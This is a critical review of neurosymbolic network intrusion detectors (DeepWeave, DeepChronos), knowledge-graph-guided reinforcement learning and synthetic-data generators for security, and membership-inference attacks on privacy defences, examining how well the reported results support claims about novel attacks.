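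The paper reports an overall accuracy of 0.97 and claims that the system adapts better to unseen threats. Accuracy alone is weak support for that claim, because it doesn't show how many new attacks the system catches. This kind of check could even make detection of novel attacks worse, because the system may dismiss a correct alert from the learned model as harmless if the graph has no rule matching the attack. The stricter test suggested for KnowML, which leaves an attack family out of both the graph and the training data, would show how many correct alerts the check removes.

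## Rules and a neural network combined in one detector

KnowGraph trains its networks first and then applies rules to their outputs. Designers can also combine the two earlier, so that the rules shape what the network learns or are used in every decision. Researchers call all of these systems neurosymbolic, but the symbolic part may be a handwritten rule or just a decision tree trained on the same traffic as the network.

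### Rules as a penalty during training

Logic Tensor Networks (LTNs) are one way to build the rule-violation term described earlier. An LTN gives every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. For a rule that should hold for all flows, it works out the rule's truth t on each flow and combines the shortfalls into one penalty:

penalty = (average of (1 − t)^p)^(1/p)

If three flows fully satisfy the earlier rule that every password-guessing flow is an attack, and the rule's truth value for a fourth is only 0.3, the penalty with p = 2 is √(0.7²/4) = 0.35. This is twice the plain average of the shortfalls. A larger p makes training concentrate on the worst exceptions.

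The penalty depends only on the network's outputs, so training can also apply it to unlabeled flows. Bizzarri, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Synergistic Approach in Network Intrusion Detection by Neurosymbolic AI*, also recommend LTNs for data in which some attacks are rare. An LTN can treat all examples of an attack as one statement, such as "every flow in this set is a port scan", so that 26 examples of a rare attack count as much as 50,000 of a common one. Ordinary training can achieve the same effect without logic by giving rare classes more weight.

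Few people have tried rule penalties on intrusion detection. Grov and colleagues used LTNs in a small 2024 experiment, mainly to show that the method was feasible. Saad and colleagues describe another 2024 system, by Bizzarri, Jalaian and colleagues, that trains a network under logical constraints on benign and malicious traffic.

How much a rule helps with novel attacks depends largely on its content. The password-guessing rule makes the network's outputs consistent, but it doesn't help the network recognise password guessing. If a new attack looks benign, the network can classify it as neither password guessing nor an attack and still fully satisfy the rule.

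### Decision trees on learned features

ODXU reads the content of each packet as a list of 1,500 bytes. A neural network compresses the list to 12 numbers, and XGBoost uses them to classify the packet. *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (Tran, Sander and colleagues, 2025) calls the system neurosymbolic because XGBoost's decision trees consist of if-then tests.

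Like the tree that Alemayehu and colleagues used against floods, these trees contain no prior knowledge. They are also harder to read, because a test might be "if the seventh number is above 0.4", and nobody knows what the seventh number means.

On CIC-IDS2017, ODXU was 96.9% accurate, compared with 93.4% and 93.9% for two ordinary neural networks. About 9% of the packets it labeled benign were attacks, compared with 25% and 19% for the networks. (The paper defines these figures as the share of attacks missed, but that is inconsistent with its accuracy scores.) We can't tell how much the trees contributed, because the main comparison leaves out both XGBoost on the raw bytes and the compressing network with a neural classifier.

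Tran and colleagues also left denial-of-service attacks out of training and tested whether the system would mark them as unfamiliar. One method used the classifier's confidence, and others trained a second model to predict when the classifier was wrong. The best AUROC was 0.745. With thresholds that flagged 5% of familiar packets, the methods flagged only 14% to 21% of the unseen attack packets. The method with the best AUROC was among the worst at these thresholds, and the confidence method was among the best.

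The result was better on ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of traffic from connected devices. With Slowloris left out, the best AUROC was 0.938, and the same method flagged 59% of Slowloris packets as unfamiliar. These results show that ODXU often treats a new attack as something it knows. An unflagged packet could still raise an alert if the classifier mistook it for a known attack, so the flagged percentages are not detection rates.

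### DeepWeave and rules with probabilities

Saad and colleagues built DeepWeave with DeepProbLog, a programming language in which facts and rules can have probabilities and a neural network can supply some of them. A small rule for SYN floods looks like this:

flood(X) if network_says_flood(X) and high_SYN_rate(X) and unfinished_handshakes(X)

In one alert the paper explains, the high SYN rate had a probability of 0.94 and the unfinished handshakes 0.88. If the network gives "flood" a probability of 0.7 and the three are independent, the rule gives 0.7 × 0.94 × 0.88 ≈ 0.58. Unlike a training penalty, this rule stays in the finished detector.

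The conditions are gradual, so a flow just below a threshold still counts a little. For a measurement v and a threshold τ, the condition "v is high" has the probability

1 / (1 + e^(−κ(v − τ)))

where κ sets how sharply it changes. With a threshold of 100 SYN packets a second and κ = 0.1, a rate of 120 gives 0.88 and a rate of 80 gives 0.12. Training adjusts κ.

A program generates the rules. For each attack, it selects the 12 measurements whose values differ most between that attack and benign traffic. It sets candidate thresholds from benign traffic alone, for example at the value that only 0.5% of benign flows exceed. It then combines up to three conditions into a rule and tests each rule on separate labeled traffic.

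How much authority a rule gets depends on its test results. A rule is "sufficient" if at least 90% of the records it matches are the right attack and it matches at most 1.5% of benign records. A "helper" rule must match at least 35% of the attack's records and at most 5% of benign ones. A "disqualifier" reliably indicates a different class, so it counts as evidence against the attack. The researchers then removed rules that relied on identifiers or known flaws in the datasets.

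This way of setting thresholds makes the rules easy to recalibrate. An "unusually high packet rate" might mean 2,000 packets a second in an office and 50 in a factory. The factory's owner can work out the new threshold from benign local traffic, without any recorded attacks.

### When the network and the rules disagree

A coupling policy determines what happens when the network and the rules give different answers. DeepWeave has seven, and the most instructive ones follow.

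| Policy | What can support an attack verdict |
|---|---|
| Hard Gate | The network and a rule together |
| Safety Net | The network or a rule |
| Guarded | The network and a rule for the same attack; a sufficient rule also weakens a "benign" verdict |
| Anchored | A sufficient rule alone, or the network with helper rules, unless a disqualifier applies |
| Deferred | The network alone when it is confident; otherwise the network and the rules |

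Suppose the network gives a flow 0.3 for denial of service and 0.7 for benign, while a sufficient rule for denial of service has a probability of 0.9. Under Guarded, the two verdicts get

denial of service: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27

benign: 0.7 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.07

The system raises an alert even though the network rated benign traffic as more likely. If the network had given denial of service a probability of only 0.01, the scores would be 0.009 for the attack and 0.099 for benign traffic, and the system would miss the attack. With a rule this strong, the network must give the attack a probability of at least 10% for the system to raise an alert.

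Some policies are poorly suited to new attack families. If no rule matches a new attack, Guarded gives every attack verdict zero support, however high the network's confidence that something is wrong. Deferred doesn't use the rules when the network is confident, so it can't correct an unknown unknown. Safety Net and Anchored let a rule raise an alert by itself, but this helps only if the new attack matches a rule for an old one.

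### Fifty labeled packets per attack

The main claim for DeepWeave is that it needs few labeled examples. The table shows results on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 packets, with 50 or 5,000 labeled packets per attack. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare attack counts as much as a common one.

| Detector | 50 packets: macro-F1 | 50 packets: benign flagged | 5,000 packets: macro-F1 | 5,000 packets: benign flagged |
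|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.632 | 7.5% | 0.863 | 1.3% |
| Rules alone | 0.725 | 4.6% | 0.857 | 0.7% |
| Random forest | 0.884 | 1.7% | 0.995 | 0.0% |
| DeepWeave, Guarded | 0.924 | 0.8% | 0.916 | 0.1% |
| DeepWeave, Anchored | 0.977 | 0.1% | 0.985 | 0.0% |

With 50 packets, adding rules under the Guarded policy raised macro-F1 from 0.632 to 0.924 and cut false positives from 7.5% to 0.8%. Most of that gain reflects how weak the network was without rules, since a random forest with no rules reached a macro-F1 of 0.884. With 5,000 packets, the random forest beat every version of DeepWeave.

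The comparison is also unequal because the program found its rules in a larger pool of labeled traffic, which the network and the forest never saw. The pool was separate from the test data, so the test labels didn't influence the rules. The paper says that DeepWeave matches a network trained on 200 times as many labels, but this figure doesn't count the labels in the pool. Saad and colleagues acknowledge that their result assumes a few current labels plus knowledge from historical data. A company with such a pool could also train a random forest on it, but the paper doesn't report how well that would work.

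Guarded's advantage over the forest was larger on flow records from CIC-IDS2017. With 50 examples per attack, Guarded scored 0.849, the forest 0.679 and the network 0.595. With 10,000, another tree-based model scored higher than Guarded, 0.936 to 0.925.

The best policy also changes with the data. With 50 examples, Deferred scored 0.951 on packets but only 0.593 on flows, where it did no better than the neural network alone. Anchored did well on both, but it flagged 9.6% of benign traffic when the detector combined packets and flows and had 5,000 examples per attack. A company would have to choose a policy before knowing which one suited its network.

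### A new network and altered attacks

To test transfer, the researchers trained DeepWeave on office traffic from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and moved it to NF-ToN-IoT-v3, which contains traffic from connected devices. Without any labels from the new traffic, the Guarded version did 14% better than the neural network alone. With a few local examples for training, its advantage was as much as 23%, and it narrowed as the number of local examples grew.

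This fits the idea that a rule about "unusually high" traffic can still work on a new network. However, detectors in the earlier tests often performed very poorly on new networks, and a detector that does 14% better than that may still be unusable.

The two datasets also contain different attack families, but the paper doesn't report how well DeepWeave caught the families missing from the office data. None of the paper's other experiments held out an attack family. Every attack in the main tests had its own labeled examples and rules, so the results are not evidence about novel attacks.

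The evasion test let an attacker delay packets, pad them, or add dummy packets, up to a fifth of the original number. The researchers edited the flow records instead of sending real traffic. The table shows how often the altered attacks succeeded, averaged in two ways.

| Detector | Average over all attack flows | Average over the five attack classes |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 23.1% | 10.0% |
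| Network alone | 31.3% | 47.3% |
| DeepWeave, Guarded | 36.6% | 25.3% |

Guarded, the combined detector, was the easiest of the three to evade when averaged over all flows, but fell between the rules and the neural network when averaged over attack classes. The paper's discussion compares 25.3% for Guarded with 23.1% and 31.3% for the separate parts, which makes the combination look almost as robust as the rules, but these figures are not all the same kind of average.

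Denial-of-service attacks account for most of the difference because they make up 68% of the attack flows. They evaded the network 13.3% of the time, the rules 32.2% and Guarded 31.2%. An attacker can evade a detector that needs two parts to agree by fooling only one of them.

Attacks evaded Safety Net 33.3% of the time over all flows, even though it should be harder to evade than the rules alone because either the rules or the neural network can raise the alert. Some attacks may have succeeded because the system picks the most probable verdict, so a high score for "benign" can outweigh a correct rule.

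The robustness of the rules also depends on what the test did not let the attacker change. Only 4.1% of altered botnet flows evaded the rules, but the test kept the port fixed. One rule for botnet traffic looks for connections to port 8080 with initial window sizes in a particular range. A real botnet's owner could defeat that rule by moving the controller to another port.

### Are mined rules background knowledge?

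DeepWeave's rules are arguably just another model trained on the same data as the network. They are mined from labeled traffic, so they can't describe an attack that the traffic didn't contain. If the data have a flaw, the rules and the network may both learn it, and their agreement would then be falsely reassuring.

One reply is that the form of the rules matters even if their content comes from data. A rule with at most three conditions is less able to memorise accidental patterns than a network with thousands of weights, and people can read it. DeepWeave's explanations contain 2.4 conditions on average, and when the researchers retrained the system five times, it used the same rule for 96.4% of flows.

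This reply is partly convincing, but the readable rules also support the objection. The botnet rule is one example, and another is a rule for port scans that relies on initial window size, the measurement that let a random forest recognise Hulk for the wrong reason. The rules for denial of service check for port 80, the usual port for web servers, although an attacker can flood other services. The researchers had removed the flaws they knew about, but they acknowledge that some port values reflect the recordings and may not work elsewhere.

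The paper also compares rules from the mining program, rules drawn from experts' descriptions of techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, and rules proposed by two AI systems, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. The AI systems received both the ATT&CK material and statistics about the traffic. The table shows one run on CIC-IDS2017 with 500 examples per attack, under the Guarded policy.

| Source of the rules | Macro-F1 | Attacks detected | Benign flagged |
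|---|---|---|---|
| Mining program | 0.430 | 51.7% | 0.06% |
| Experts and MITRE ATT&CK | 0.440 | 70.2% | 0.21% |
| Codex | 0.767 | 76.9% | 0.78% |
| Claude | 0.703 | 61.8% | 0.60% |
| DeepWeave's existing rules | 0.841 | 96.5% | 1.16% |

The experts' rules caught more attacks than the mined ones but raised over three times as many false alerts, so neither is clearly better. Both performed far worse than the existing rules. This is puzzling because the paper describes the existing rules as automatically mined, with bad ones then removed by hand. Part of the gap may come from the 1% limit on false alerts used to select the new rules, which the existing set exceeds. The rest of the gap suggests that the main results depend on choices the automatic procedure doesn't reproduce.

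Human-written rules performed badly in another comparison, which tested Suricata, a widely used signature-based detector. With a standard set of rules, Suricata caught 18.4% of attacks in the packet data. Adding rules based on published descriptions of the attacks raised this to 86.8%, but Suricata flagged about 28% of benign traffic in both cases. Few companies would tolerate that many false alerts, so the test setup may be partly to blame.

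Researchers could separate the effect of background knowledge from that of extra data by comparing three detectors: one with the mined rules, one whose network is also trained on the labeled pool those rules were mined from, and one with rules from experts who had never seen the dataset. If the first two performed equally well, the benefit of the mined rules would come from the labels in the pool.

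### DeepChronos and attacks in several steps

Three of DeepWeave's four designers also worked on *DEEPCHRONOS* (Burkow, Agiollo and colleagues, 2026), a detector with hand-written rules. A serious intrusion usually takes several steps. An attacker might scan the network, break into a machine and then steal data. DeepChronos uses the steps it has already detected when it classifies the next flow, whereas many security systems detect suspicious events separately and connect them afterwards.

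Its central rule is

phase(X) if earlier_phases_seen and matches_phase_rule(X) and network_says_malicious(X)

The phase rules come from documented attacks, expert knowledge and signatures for existing detectors. For example, an intruder can smuggle data out through DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. The rule for this attack matches UDP traffic sent from one internal machine to port 53 on another. Every ordinary DNS lookup inside the network also matches, so the neural network has to distinguish theft from normal use.

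The network is a small LSTM that takes the last 10 or 100 flows as input. A separate memory records which phases have occurred between particular addresses, so the system can connect steps that are days apart. By default, it raises an alarm only after two different phases.

The table shows results on two sets of simulated attacks, AIT-LDS V2 from 2022 and DARPA 2000. For DeepChronos, it shows the result from the better of two training methods on each dataset.

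| Detector | AIT: macro-F1 | AIT: benign flagged | DARPA: macro-F1 | DARPA: benign flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.880 | 0.18% | 0.827 | 0.03% |
| Rules alone | 0.631 | 6.3% | 0.891 | 9.0% |
| DeepChronos | 0.944 | 0.03% | 0.940 | 0.015% |

The combination clearly performs better than either part alone, and its false-positive rates are low. On a million benign flows, the AIT rates would mean about 300 false detections instead of 1,800, and the requirement for two phases would remove some of those. Macro-F1 is less stable than it looks, because the AIT recordings used contain only 26 and 28 flows from the break-in, and macro-F1 gives these as much weight as thousands of scans.

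The phase rules seem to matter more than the ordering rules. With only the ordering rules added, DeepChronos scored 0.878 on the AIT data, no better than the network alone. But on the DARPA data, the ordering rules raised the score from 0.827 to 0.872.

Even that gain may not hold in practice, because the experiments updated the memory with the true phases of the attack instead of the system's own detections. Under the strict ordering, this left only two possible answers for each flow, the next phase or benign, and the network alone did not have this help. Burkow and colleagues acknowledge that the results therefore apply to a controlled history and don't include errors that build on earlier errors.

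They also tested incomplete memory by erasing the history for 30% of the flows in the second phase. The original rules missed 514 of those flows, while a looser rule that let the second phase occur without the first missed 13. But the researchers knew which step would be missing and loosened the rule for that step.

The order itself is a bigger problem. The creators of the AIT data placed the data theft near the start of the recording to challenge anomaly detectors that expect clean training data. Burkow and colleagues kept this order in their rules, so DeepChronos treats a scan as plausible only after data theft. On a real network, where a scan usually comes first, this rule would hide the scan. Hand-written rules can therefore fit a dataset's peculiarities, just as mined rules can.

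DeepChronos had mixed results in transfer tests. When it was trained on one AIT recording and tested on another of the same general attack, its macro-F1 was 0.721, compared with 0.596 for the network alone. Both failed almost completely on password cracking. When trained on one DARPA sensor's recording and tested on another's, DeepChronos scored 0.912 and the network alone scored 0.410, but both sensors had recorded the same attack.

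DeepChronos would probably do badly on an unfamiliar kind of attack, because it defines benign traffic as traffic that fits none of its attack phases. Under this closed-world assumption, if no phase describes an activity, the system labels it benign, even if the neural network classifies it as malicious with complete confidence. The researchers also assumed that attackers don't adapt, so they didn't test what happens if an intruder skips or reorders the steps.

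### Right answers from the wrong concepts

A combined system can also satisfy correct rules for the wrong reasons. Marconato and colleagues analysed this problem, called reasoning shortcuts, in 2023. It arises when the network must recognise unlabelled concepts and training checks only the final answer that the rules derive from them.

Let c be the true concepts in an input, β the rules that turn concepts into an answer, and α the way the network's concepts differ from the true ones. The network has found a shortcut if

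β(α(c)) = β(c) for every training example, although α(c) ≠ c for some possible input

Suppose a rule reports a flood when the SYN rate is high and many handshakes are unfinished. The network has to recognise both conditions from raw traffic, but the training examples are labelled only "flood" or "no flood". If the two conditions always occur together in the training data, the network can use the SYN rate to detect both and still classify every training example correctly. If an online shop then starts a sale, thousands of customers may connect and complete their handshakes. The network correctly reports a high SYN rate but wrongly reports many unfinished handshakes, so the rule raises a false alert and gives the analyst a false explanation for it.

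The main remedy is to label some of the concepts themselves. More varied training data can also help, because in this example a single quiet flood or busy sale would break the link.

DeepWeave is less exposed to this problem than many such systems, because it computes conditions such as the SYN rate directly from the traffic. Its network predicts the type of attack, and the training data include labels for that type. DeepChronos is more exposed when it trains the network and rules together from the start. If a benign flow matches no phase rule, the system gives the right answer regardless of the network's output, so the network learns nothing from that flow. The network's "malicious" output may come to mean only "unusual among flows that match a rule".

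DeepChronos's other training method reduces this risk by first training the network separately. In the test on a second AIT recording, however, training everything together worked better, with a macro-F1 of 0.721 compared with 0.639. This result shows no sign of a harmful shortcut but doesn't rule one out, because macro-F1 measures the combined system's final answers. A more direct check would be to compare the network's own "malicious" predictions with the true labels on flows that match no rule.

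## A security knowledge graph that guides a simulated defender and a data generator

Security teams often first learn about a new attack from a written report of its use against someone else. *Knowledge-enhanced Neuro-Symbolic AI for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Piplai, Kotal and colleagues, 2023) proposes turning such reports into a knowledge graph to guide machine learning systems.

They argue that this suits security and privacy because both involve unknown unknowns, where neural networks can neither explain their decisions nor guarantee safe behaviour. A program that looks for vulnerabilities learns only the ones in its training data, and a program that generates artificial records repeats only the categories it has seen. Written knowledge could supply some of what the training data lacks. They acknowledge that the graph may also lack details of emerging threats, so they combine it with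 methods that explore.

### From a threat report to a query

The group built the graph from 474 technical reports and many shorter posts. Neural networks picked out the things named in the text and predicted how they were related, which produced triples such as

(malware X, has indicator, "high nice values")

The vocabulary follows STIX, an industry standard for exchanging threat information, and includes classes such as malware, attack pattern, vulnerability and course of action. The group added terms for malware's effects on a computer, such as which measurements rise while it runs.

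One published query looks up which malware has a particular file hash, which attack pattern it uses, and which system measurements increase while it is active. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one byte of the file changes the hash, so the query finds nothing for a new variant. The query as printed also doesn't link the measurements to the malware, so in a graph that covers many programs, it would return every measurement that any of them increases.

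The triple above shows that somebody still has to interpret the graph. A nice value sets a program's priority on Unix-like systems, where −20 is the highest priority and 19 the lowest. "High nice values" literally means low priority, but the researchers understood the report to mean high priority and looked for values near −20. A program using the literal meaning would have searched near 19, the wrong end of the scale.

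### Learning by trial and reward

The graph's first use is in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. A common version, Q-learning, estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s and updates it after each attempt:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [reward + γ × (highest Q in the next state) − Q(s, a)]

Here α sets how fast the estimate changes, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a defender's estimate for patching a server is 0. Patching earns a reward of 10, the best action afterwards is worth 20, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The new estimate is 0.5 × (10 + 18) = 14.

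A knowledge graph can increase the reward for states that match known facts, or change which actions the program tries first. The original studies offer much weaker support for the graph than the figures in the 2023 proposal suggest. The proposal reports that training episodes were 8% shorter, detection rose 4% in three of four malware families, and 78% of a network was still available after an attack instead of 25%.

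### One malicious process among 99

In *Using Knowledge Graphs and Reinforcement Learning for Malware Analysis* (2020), Piplai, Ranade and colleagues recorded a computer's activity for an hour, with malware active in the second half. Their program learned a score for each of 99 processes, with the lowest scores marking the most suspicious. At first, the reward depended only on whether disk or network activity fell after a process started.

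With this reward, the known malicious process ranked ninth. It moved to eighth when the researchers added the nice value to the reward, and to first when they also added a second report's statement that a related botnet creates many threads. When they used the nice value only to decide which processes to try first, the malicious process fell to eleventh.

Moving from ninth to first would save an analyst some time, but this is the result for one process, and the paper doesn't give the weights behind it. The researchers also found their reports by searching the web for the malware's hash or family, so the test shows that a description of known malware can help find that malware. *Reinforcement Learning for an Efficient and Effective Malware Investigation* (2024) points out that the study doesn't specify which prior knowledge is relevant to new malware, or whether knowledge of past cases might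 bias the search.

The 8% figure that the proposal cites for faster learning does not appear in this study. The average episode took longer when the graph guided exploration, which the researchers attribute to the first half hour, when there was nothing malicious to find. An episode is a round of training, so shorter episodes would speed up training without necessarily improving detection.

### Four malware families

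The 4% figure comes from a 2023 experiment on 25 malware samples, which Piplai, Joshi and Finin describe in *Offline RL+CKG*. Their program learned from fixed recordings instead of trying actions on a live system. Such programs tend to overestimate the value of actions missing from the recordings, so the researchers used conservative Q-learning, which lowers those estimates.

This caution is a drawback when malware behaves in a new way, because the recordings don't contain that behaviour. If a report says that a family's malicious process creates many threads, the graph can justify raising the estimate for that combination even though nobody recorded it. Of the group's methods, this one is aimed most directly at new variants.

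The table shows what share of the highest-valued 10% of state-action pairs involved a malicious process. β sets the strength of the graph's influence.

| Malware family | Without the graph | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acidbox | 68% | 73% | 71% |
| RogueRobin | 87% | 89% | 91% |
| vhd | 93% | 91% | 91% |
| hiddenwasp | 86% | 93% | 93% |
| One model for all four | 74% | 72% | 72% |

Results improved for three families by about 5 percentage points on average, which is close to the reported 4%. They got worse for the fourth family and for the model trained on all four. Piplai and colleagues suggest that a fact about one family may mislead the model about another. A defender facing unidentified malware would not know which family's model to use, so the last row may be the most relevant to novel attacks.

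The researchers calculated these percentages on the recordings used for training. The percentages don't show how many malicious processes the program missed, so they are not detection rates.

The formula raises another doubt. Training minimises

cβ × (average value of the highest-valued actions) − c × (average value of recorded pairs) − β × (average value of pairs in the graph) + prediction error

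where c sets how conservative the learner is. Ordinary conservative Q-learning has no graph term, and its first term has the weight c instead of cβ. As printed, setting β to 0.05 adds the graph but also cuts the penalty on unrecorded behaviour to a twentieth. Some of the change could therefore come from a less cautious learner. The text suggests that β may apply only where the graph contains evidence, which would make this less of a problem. Repeating the experiment with random facts in place of the graph's would settle it.

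### Keeping a simulated network running

The availability figures come from *Knowledge Guided Two-player Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Attacks and Defenses*, in which Piplai, Anoruo and colleagues simulated 15 machines in CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator of attacks on computer networks. An attacker learned to take over the machines while a defender learned to stop it by patching flaws, reinstalling machines, changing firewall rules or shutting down services.

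In this experiment, the graph influenced which actions the defender tried, not the reward. If the graph listed a countermeasure for a vulnerability, the software matched its wording to one of the defender's numbered actions, b*. Early in training, the defender chose action b with a probability proportional to

exp(−½ × ((b − b*) / σ)²)

The defender would try the recommended action about 40% of the time with σ = 1, but only about 8% of the time with σ = 5. The software increased σ during training so that the defender would try other actions too. If the graph had no countermeasure, the defender explored at random, so it gets no guidance on vulnerabilities that are missing from the graph.

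Neither 78% nor 25% appears in the study's text. They may come from its chart of network availability, but that chart compares the guided, learning defender with the simulator's built-in defender, which acts at random and takes several actions at a time. Because the two differ in learning and number of actions as well as guidance, the chart can't support the proposal's claim about what happens "when knowledge guidance was not utilized". Piplai's dissertation, *Knowledge Graphs and Reinforcement Learning*, also attributes a 50% increase in availability to prior knowledge.

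The chart supports the more modest claim that both defenders limited the attacker's reward to a similar level, but that the learning defender kept much more of the network running.

The study compared the guided and unguided versions only on the length of training episodes, and each version finished some episodes sooner than the other. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because an episode ended when either side reached its goal, so a short episode could mean that the attacker had won quickly.

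### Artificial records that companies can share

The graph's second use is to address the shortage of training data. Companies rarely share network records, because the records reveal what their users do. They could share artificial records instead, if these were realistic enough to train a detector and did not reveal the originals.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) produces such records by training two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into artificial records, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a record is real. In a conditional GAN, the generator also receives a requirement, such as "protocol = UDP", so the designers can ask for rare kinds of record. With x for a real record, z for random numbers, y for the requirement, G for the generator and D for the discriminator, training seeks

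min over G, max over D: average of log D(x | y) + average of log(1 − D(G(z | y)))

The discriminator improves at telling the two kinds of record apart, and the generator improves at fooling it.

An ordinary conditional GAN can't produce a port or protocol that was missing from its training data. The 2023 proposal would add valid alternatives from the graph. For example, the attack catalogued as CVE-1999-0003 uses ports between 32771 and 34000. If a company recorded it only on port 32800, the graph could supply the other ports, which would make the artificial data more varied and reveal less about the company's real data.

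### PriveTAB and t-closeness

The group's first version, *PriveTAB* (Kotal, Piplai and colleagues, 2022), had no graph. It generated records with a conditional GAN for tables and checked them with a privacy measure called t-closeness, which requires the sensitive values in each group of similar records to have nearly the same distribution as in the whole table. Otherwise, anyone who knows a person's group learns something about that person.

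Suppose 5% of a company's employees visit job-search sites, but 90% of those in one small office do. For categories like this, the distance between the distributions is half the sum of the differences:

½ × (|0.90 − 0.05| + |0.10 − 0.95|) = 0.85

The table satisfies t-closeness only if this distance is at most t for every group. PriveTAB set t at 0.6, which is a loose limit because the distance can never exceed 1. An office where 65% of employees visited such sites would narrowly pass.

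PriveTAB also applied the measure differently, comparing each column of the whole artificial table with the same column of the original rather than each group with its table. An exact copy of the original would get zero, the best possible score, so the check measures resemblance more than privacy. The researchers also ensured that no complete row was repeated and replaced internet addresses with hashes, but they did not test whether an attacker could recover private information. *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data* (2022) notes that useful artificial data can still leak sensitive information.

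The artificial records worked well as training data. On a task that separated real security alerts from false alarms, a classifier trained on real data had an AUROC of 0.92, and one trained on artificial data had 0.91. On five unrelated tables, training on artificial data lowered accuracy by 0 to 7 percentage points. All the classifiers were tested on real records from the same source as the originals, so these results provide little evidence about how they would handle new attacks.

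### KiNETGAN

In *KiNETGAN* (2024), Kotal, Luton and Joshi added the graph as a second discriminator. The ordinary discriminator scores whether a record looks real, and the new one scores whether its combination of values is valid. The generator's penalty depends on the sum of the two scores, so the generator learns to avoid records such as the port 80 attack described above.

The researchers tested KiNETGAN on UNSW-NB15 and on 14,520 records from their own lab. In the lab, they connected devices including a camera, a smart plug and a motion sensor, then simulated attacks such as traffic flooding. Detectors trained on KiNETGAN's artificial records averaged 81% accuracy on the lab data and 78% on UNSW-NB15, better than detectors trained on records from the rival generators. The paper gives no detection or false-positive rates, so it is unclear how useful these detectors would be.

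According to the published table, KiNETGAN's records were also at least as close to the originals as any rival's. On one distance measure for UNSW-NB15, the table gives 0.03 for KiNETGAN and 0.20 for the best rival, but the paper's text gives 0.16 for KiNETGAN, which would make its advantage much smaller.

These comparisons don't isolate the graph's effect, because KiNETGAN also has its own way of balancing rare and common values. Kotal and colleagues don't report results for a version without the graph. They also don't report how many invalid records each generator produced, which would be the most direct test of the second discriminator. Closeness to the original data is a poor substitute for that count, because the artificial data would move further from the original if the graph supplied valid ports that the original lacked, as the 2023 proposal intended.

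The privacy results were mixed. Attackers guessing whether a record had been in the training data were right 50% to 54% of the time, which is close to chance. But an attacker who already had 90% of the lab data could re-identify records with 88% accuracy. The rival generators protected privacy less well on this test.

### Attacks missing from both the data and the graph

None of these experiments tested an attack known to be absent from both the training data and the graph. The 2020 study looked up its own malware in the graph. The four-family experiment used graph information about the same families. The simulator used the graph both to create the network's vulnerabilities and to advise the defender. PriveTAB had no graph, and KiNETGAN did not hold out any attack.

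The simulator's designers must also specify in advance what each successful exploit does, so an attacker can discover a new sequence of known exploits but not a new flaw in real software. Piplai and colleagues hope that better simulations will uncover zero-days. For now, a simulation like this can compare defensive strategies, provided the defenders differ in only one respect. Twenty-five malware samples and 12 simulator training episodes are each too few to show whether a difference of a few percentage points would recur in another run.

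A graph of threat reports could still help against attacks that are new to one company but already seen elsewhere. The 2022 study cites an estimate that attackers use 99% of malware programs only once before modifying them, so a report on the last version may be the best information available on the next. Because the reports are dated, researchers could build the graph only from those before a cut-off date, as suggested for KnowML's graph, then add later reports one at a time to measure how much each helps.

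## Privacy protections faced with new attacks and unfamiliar data

Like intrusion detectors, privacy protections can face attacks that their designers never tested, or data unlike their training data. New attacks are the main danger for models trained on private records. Programs that remove names from documents must also handle unfamiliar data.

### Was this person in the training data?

In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of its HIV clinic's patients and lets outsiders use it. Anyone who can show that a colleague's record was in the training data learns the colleague's diagnosis, even if the model never outputs a record.

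This is possible because models usually do better on examples they trained on. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, used an attack called LiRA that exploits the difference. The attacker trains many substitute models on similar data, some with the target record and some without it, and notes how confident each one is about that record. Say the confidence is typically around 95% with the record and 60% without it. If the hospital's model is 94% confident, the record was probably in its training data. LiRA expresses this as a ratio:

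score = likelihood of this confidence if the record was in the data / likelihood if it was not

If the score exceeds a threshold, the attacker claims that the record was in the data. As with a detector, a higher threshold reduces false claims but also correct ones.

### How an average hides exposed people

Researchers have usually judged a defence by the share of all training records that an attack identifies, which can hide the exposure of individuals. Aerni and colleagues show this with a deliberately useless defence that reveals whether one particular person was in the data and nothing about anyone else. In a test on 50,000 people, an attacker who wrongly labels 0.1% of non-members as members would correctly identify at most 0.102% of members. The defence looks almost perfect, and would look even better with more people in the test, although one person has no privacy.

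Ordinary models also expose some records far more than others. Researchers used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 training photos in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes. With false claims held to 0.1%, the attack identified 4% of training photos on average, but the most exposed photo 99.9% of the time.

The most exposed photos were mislabeled, ambiguous or odd, such as a boat on land or people labeled as a truck. General patterns don't help a model classify such photos, so it tends to memorise them. In medical data, the equivalent might be a patient with a very rare disease, who may also be harmed most by exposure.

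### Five defences tested again

Few researchers can train 20,000 models for every defence they test, so Aerni and colleagues made 500 canaries, which are records likely to be as vulnerable as the most exposed real ones. They trained 64 models with each of five defences, put each canary in the training data of half the models, and measured how many canaries an attack identified. They also adapted the attacks to each defence, as testers of intrusion detectors should do.

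One defence, HAMP, replaces the model's confidence scores with random values that keep the classes in the same order. The standard attack relies on these scores and identified only 2.1% of ordinary training photos. An adapted attack instead checked whether the model still classified shifted and mirrored copies of a photo correctly. It identified almost three times as many.

Another defence, SELENA, trains several teacher models on different parts of the data. A student model then learns about each record only from teachers that did not train on it. The SELENA paper proves that querying the teachers about a record in this way reveals nothing about whether that record was in the data.

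SELENA's privacy proof did not account for the effect of other records. If the data contain a mislabeled photo and a near-copy of it, teachers trained on the mislabeled photo can pass its wrong label to the student when they label the copy. The attack identified 13.8% of mislabeled photos that had no copy and 52.7% of those that could have one in the training data. SELENA's designers had considered such pairs unlikely, but Aerni and colleagues found some in CIFAR-10.

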